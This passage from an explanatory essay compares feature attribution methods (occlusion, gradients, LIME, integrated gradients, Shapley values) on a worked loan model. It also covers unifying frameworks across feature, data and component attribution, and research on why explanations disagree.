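DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit. They can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so they can't be approximating the function. Han's team also exclude guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, arguing that their maps can be independent of the model. This is hard to reconcile with the randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM's maps changed with the network's weights.

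Han's team prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighborhood, its largest error in some other neighborhood is at least the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the same form could achieve over all inputs. For the loan model, every additive surrogate is off by at least half a point for at least one of the four kinds of applicant. A surrogate that is exact for our applicant must therefore be off by at least that much for one of the other three kinds.

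They recommend choosing a method that would recover the model's coefficients if the model were linear. For continuous features, this favors gradients and SmoothGrad, but it seems the wrong test for somebody who wants to divide up a score. Suppose the lender's linear model adds 0.1 points per thousand dollars of debt, and an applicant owes $30,000. Three different numbers for debt are all correct: the gradient is 0.1, gradient times input is 3, and the contribution compared with the average applicant, who owes $20,000, is 1. Chen (2022), in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*, points out that gradient times input implicitly compares the feature's value with zero.

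### Why the loan scores differ

We can now compare the scores that the main methods gave the original loan applicant for the model f = 2·x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂.

| Method | Missed payment | High debt | Sum | Average value of the other feature (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Gradient | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| LIME | 10/3 | 7/3 | 17/3 | 2/3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1/2 |
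| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1/2 |

The last column accounts for all the differences. A missed payment is worth 2 + 2·x₂ points, which depends on whether the applicant also has high debt. Each method averages this effect over some set of values for x₂. If w is the average, then

φ₁ = 2 + 2w and φ₂ = 1 + 2w.

Occlusion and the gradient leave the other feature at 1. The other feature averages 1/2 along the line that integrated gradients follows, and it is already present in half the orders in Shapley's calculation. With the kernel we chose, LIME puts two-thirds of its weight on samples where the other feature is present.

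The scores add up to 3 + 4w, which equals 5 only when w is 1/2. Completeness therefore determines the division here, but only for methods that use the same w for both features. A method that always adds the missed payment first uses 0 for one feature and 1 for the other, and its scores of 2 and 3 also add up to 5.

The methods agree partly because the model is so simple. Occlusion and the gradient give different results on the saturation example, as do integrated gradients and Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂).

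### Can the comparison extend to data and components?

Zhang and colleagues make the broadest claim. They argue that feature, data and component attribution share three techniques and differ mainly in what they score. This table gives examples from their classification.

| Technique | Features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, one at a time | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
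| Perturbation, Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First derivatives | Gradient times input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | None listed |
| Adding up along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

Neuron Shapley treats neurons as players in a game. COAR learns a score for each component and predicts the effect of removing a group by adding its members' scores, as a datamodel does for training examples. GradDot takes the dot product of the loss gradients for a training example and a test example. Integrated Hessians scores interactions between features.

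Unlike the other two frameworks, this one is a classification, with no theorem connecting the columns. Zhang's team hypothesize that Han's idea of local approximation might extend to data and components. They also hoped that gaps in the table would suggest new methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) has since filled the gap in the fourth row by using second derivatives to correct scores for components, though the table may not have prompted that work.

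Methods in the same row can have little in common. Training searches for a minimum of the loss, and influence functions need the Hessian of that loss to calculate how the minimum moves when an example's weight changes. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives of the output with respect to the input to detect whether two features interact. The methods in the path row have even less in common. Integrated gradients follows a line between two inputs, TracIn follows the steps of a training run, and path patching follows a route through the network. Zhang's team acknowledge that these are different kinds of path and describe the shared ideas as high-level.

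### What is left after a removal?

The analogy is weakest for removal. To remove a feature, somebody has to choose a replacement value, and Covert and colleagues count fourteen ways in which existing methods do this. Some hardly remove the feature. Blurring part of a photograph, for example, doesn't hide something as large as a mountain.

They also prove that if we read the model's output with some features missing as a prediction from the remaining features, only one of the options is consistent with the laws of probability for a given distribution of the data. That option averages over the missing features given the known ones, as conditional SHAP does. This is a good argument for conditional values when the question is about information. It doesn't affect Janzing and colleagues' argument for interventional values, which concerns how the model responds to its inputs.

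Removing a training example requires no replacement value, but it does require a new training run, which produces a different model. A score for an example is usually a claim about what the training algorithm would have produced, while scores for features and components are claims about a model that already exists. (TracIn is an exception, since it describes the run that actually took place.)

Removing a component is more like removing a feature, because researchers overwrite a value and leave the rest of the model alone. But the output may then change both because the component's contribution is gone and because later layers receive values that didn't occur in training. Retraining the network without the component would avoid the second problem, but the other components could then learn to do its job. Permutation importance for random forests raised the same difficulty.

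The boundaries between these methods aren't completely sharp. The first version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method removed features by training a separate model for every subset, and a method called INVASE trains its model on inputs with features already missing. Both reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but we can't learn from a separately trained model how the original one used a feature.

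### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers also asked what counts as a disagreement.

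| Kind of disagreement | Number who looked for it |
|---|---|
| The top features are different | 21 of 25 |
| The top features have different signs | 19 of 25 |
| The top features are in a different order | 18 of 25 |
| Certain features of interest are in a different order | 16 of 25 |

Almost nobody compared the scores themselves. All but one thought that the values from different methods weren't directly comparable.

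Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k.

Rank agreement also requires a feature to be in the same position in both lists, sign agreement requires it to have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of a set of features chosen by the user. The methods in our loan table agree perfectly by all six measures because they all put the missed payment first and give both features positive scores.

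Krishna's team found that different methods often disagree when explaining real models, across several types of model and data. The team also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide. The percentage is rough because the group was small, but it is worrying that people who use these tools regularly had no better way to choose.

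One response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much explanations disagree by adjusting the model's training. This might be convenient, but it is not clear that the explanations become more accurate. One way to make methods agree is to push the model towards a simpler function, on which their different averages happen to coincide.

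*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is harsher, arguing that a single explanation gives us no tangible information about a complex model's decision function unless we also know that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. The paper therefore casts doubt on whether current methods could be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act. The loan example fits this argument, since Shapley values of 3 and 2 are compatible with models both with and without an interaction. The objection doesn't seem to apply to occlusion for the one change it makes, because its score of 4 is how much the model's output changes when we remove the missed payment.

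### Errors or different questions?

Han and colleagues explain that methods disagree because they approximate the model over different neighborhoods and measure the mismatch differently. Sarpong and Commey go further and say it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct.

This can account even for conflicts that look like mistakes, because two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be right. One of Krishna's interviewees had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial, and thought this affected whether the prediction could be trusted. Model B from the discussion of the impossibility theorem, whose output rises and then falls, shows how both signs can be right. Integrated gradients gives +1 because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, and the gradient is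 −1 because raising the feature further would lower the output.

Other disagreements are errors, such as those from too few samples in LIME or too few steps in integrated gradients. More samples or steps will shrink them. If two methods still disagree after that, it makes sense to compare their baselines and the inputs they average over.

Benchmarks can't settle which method is best unless their designers first decide what they want to know. Han's team explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. Which methods did best depended on how the team altered the features. Methods that switch features off or scale the input did best when the features were replaced with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the team added a little noise instead.

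The methods measure different things, which explains most of the disagreement we have seen, but that doesn't make every score suitable for every purpose. The loan applicant may want to know how far her score would fall without the missed payment, and the answer is 4. If she averaged the results of the five methods in our table to be safe, she would get about 3.5, which doesn't measure that fall or any of the other things the methods are meant to measure.
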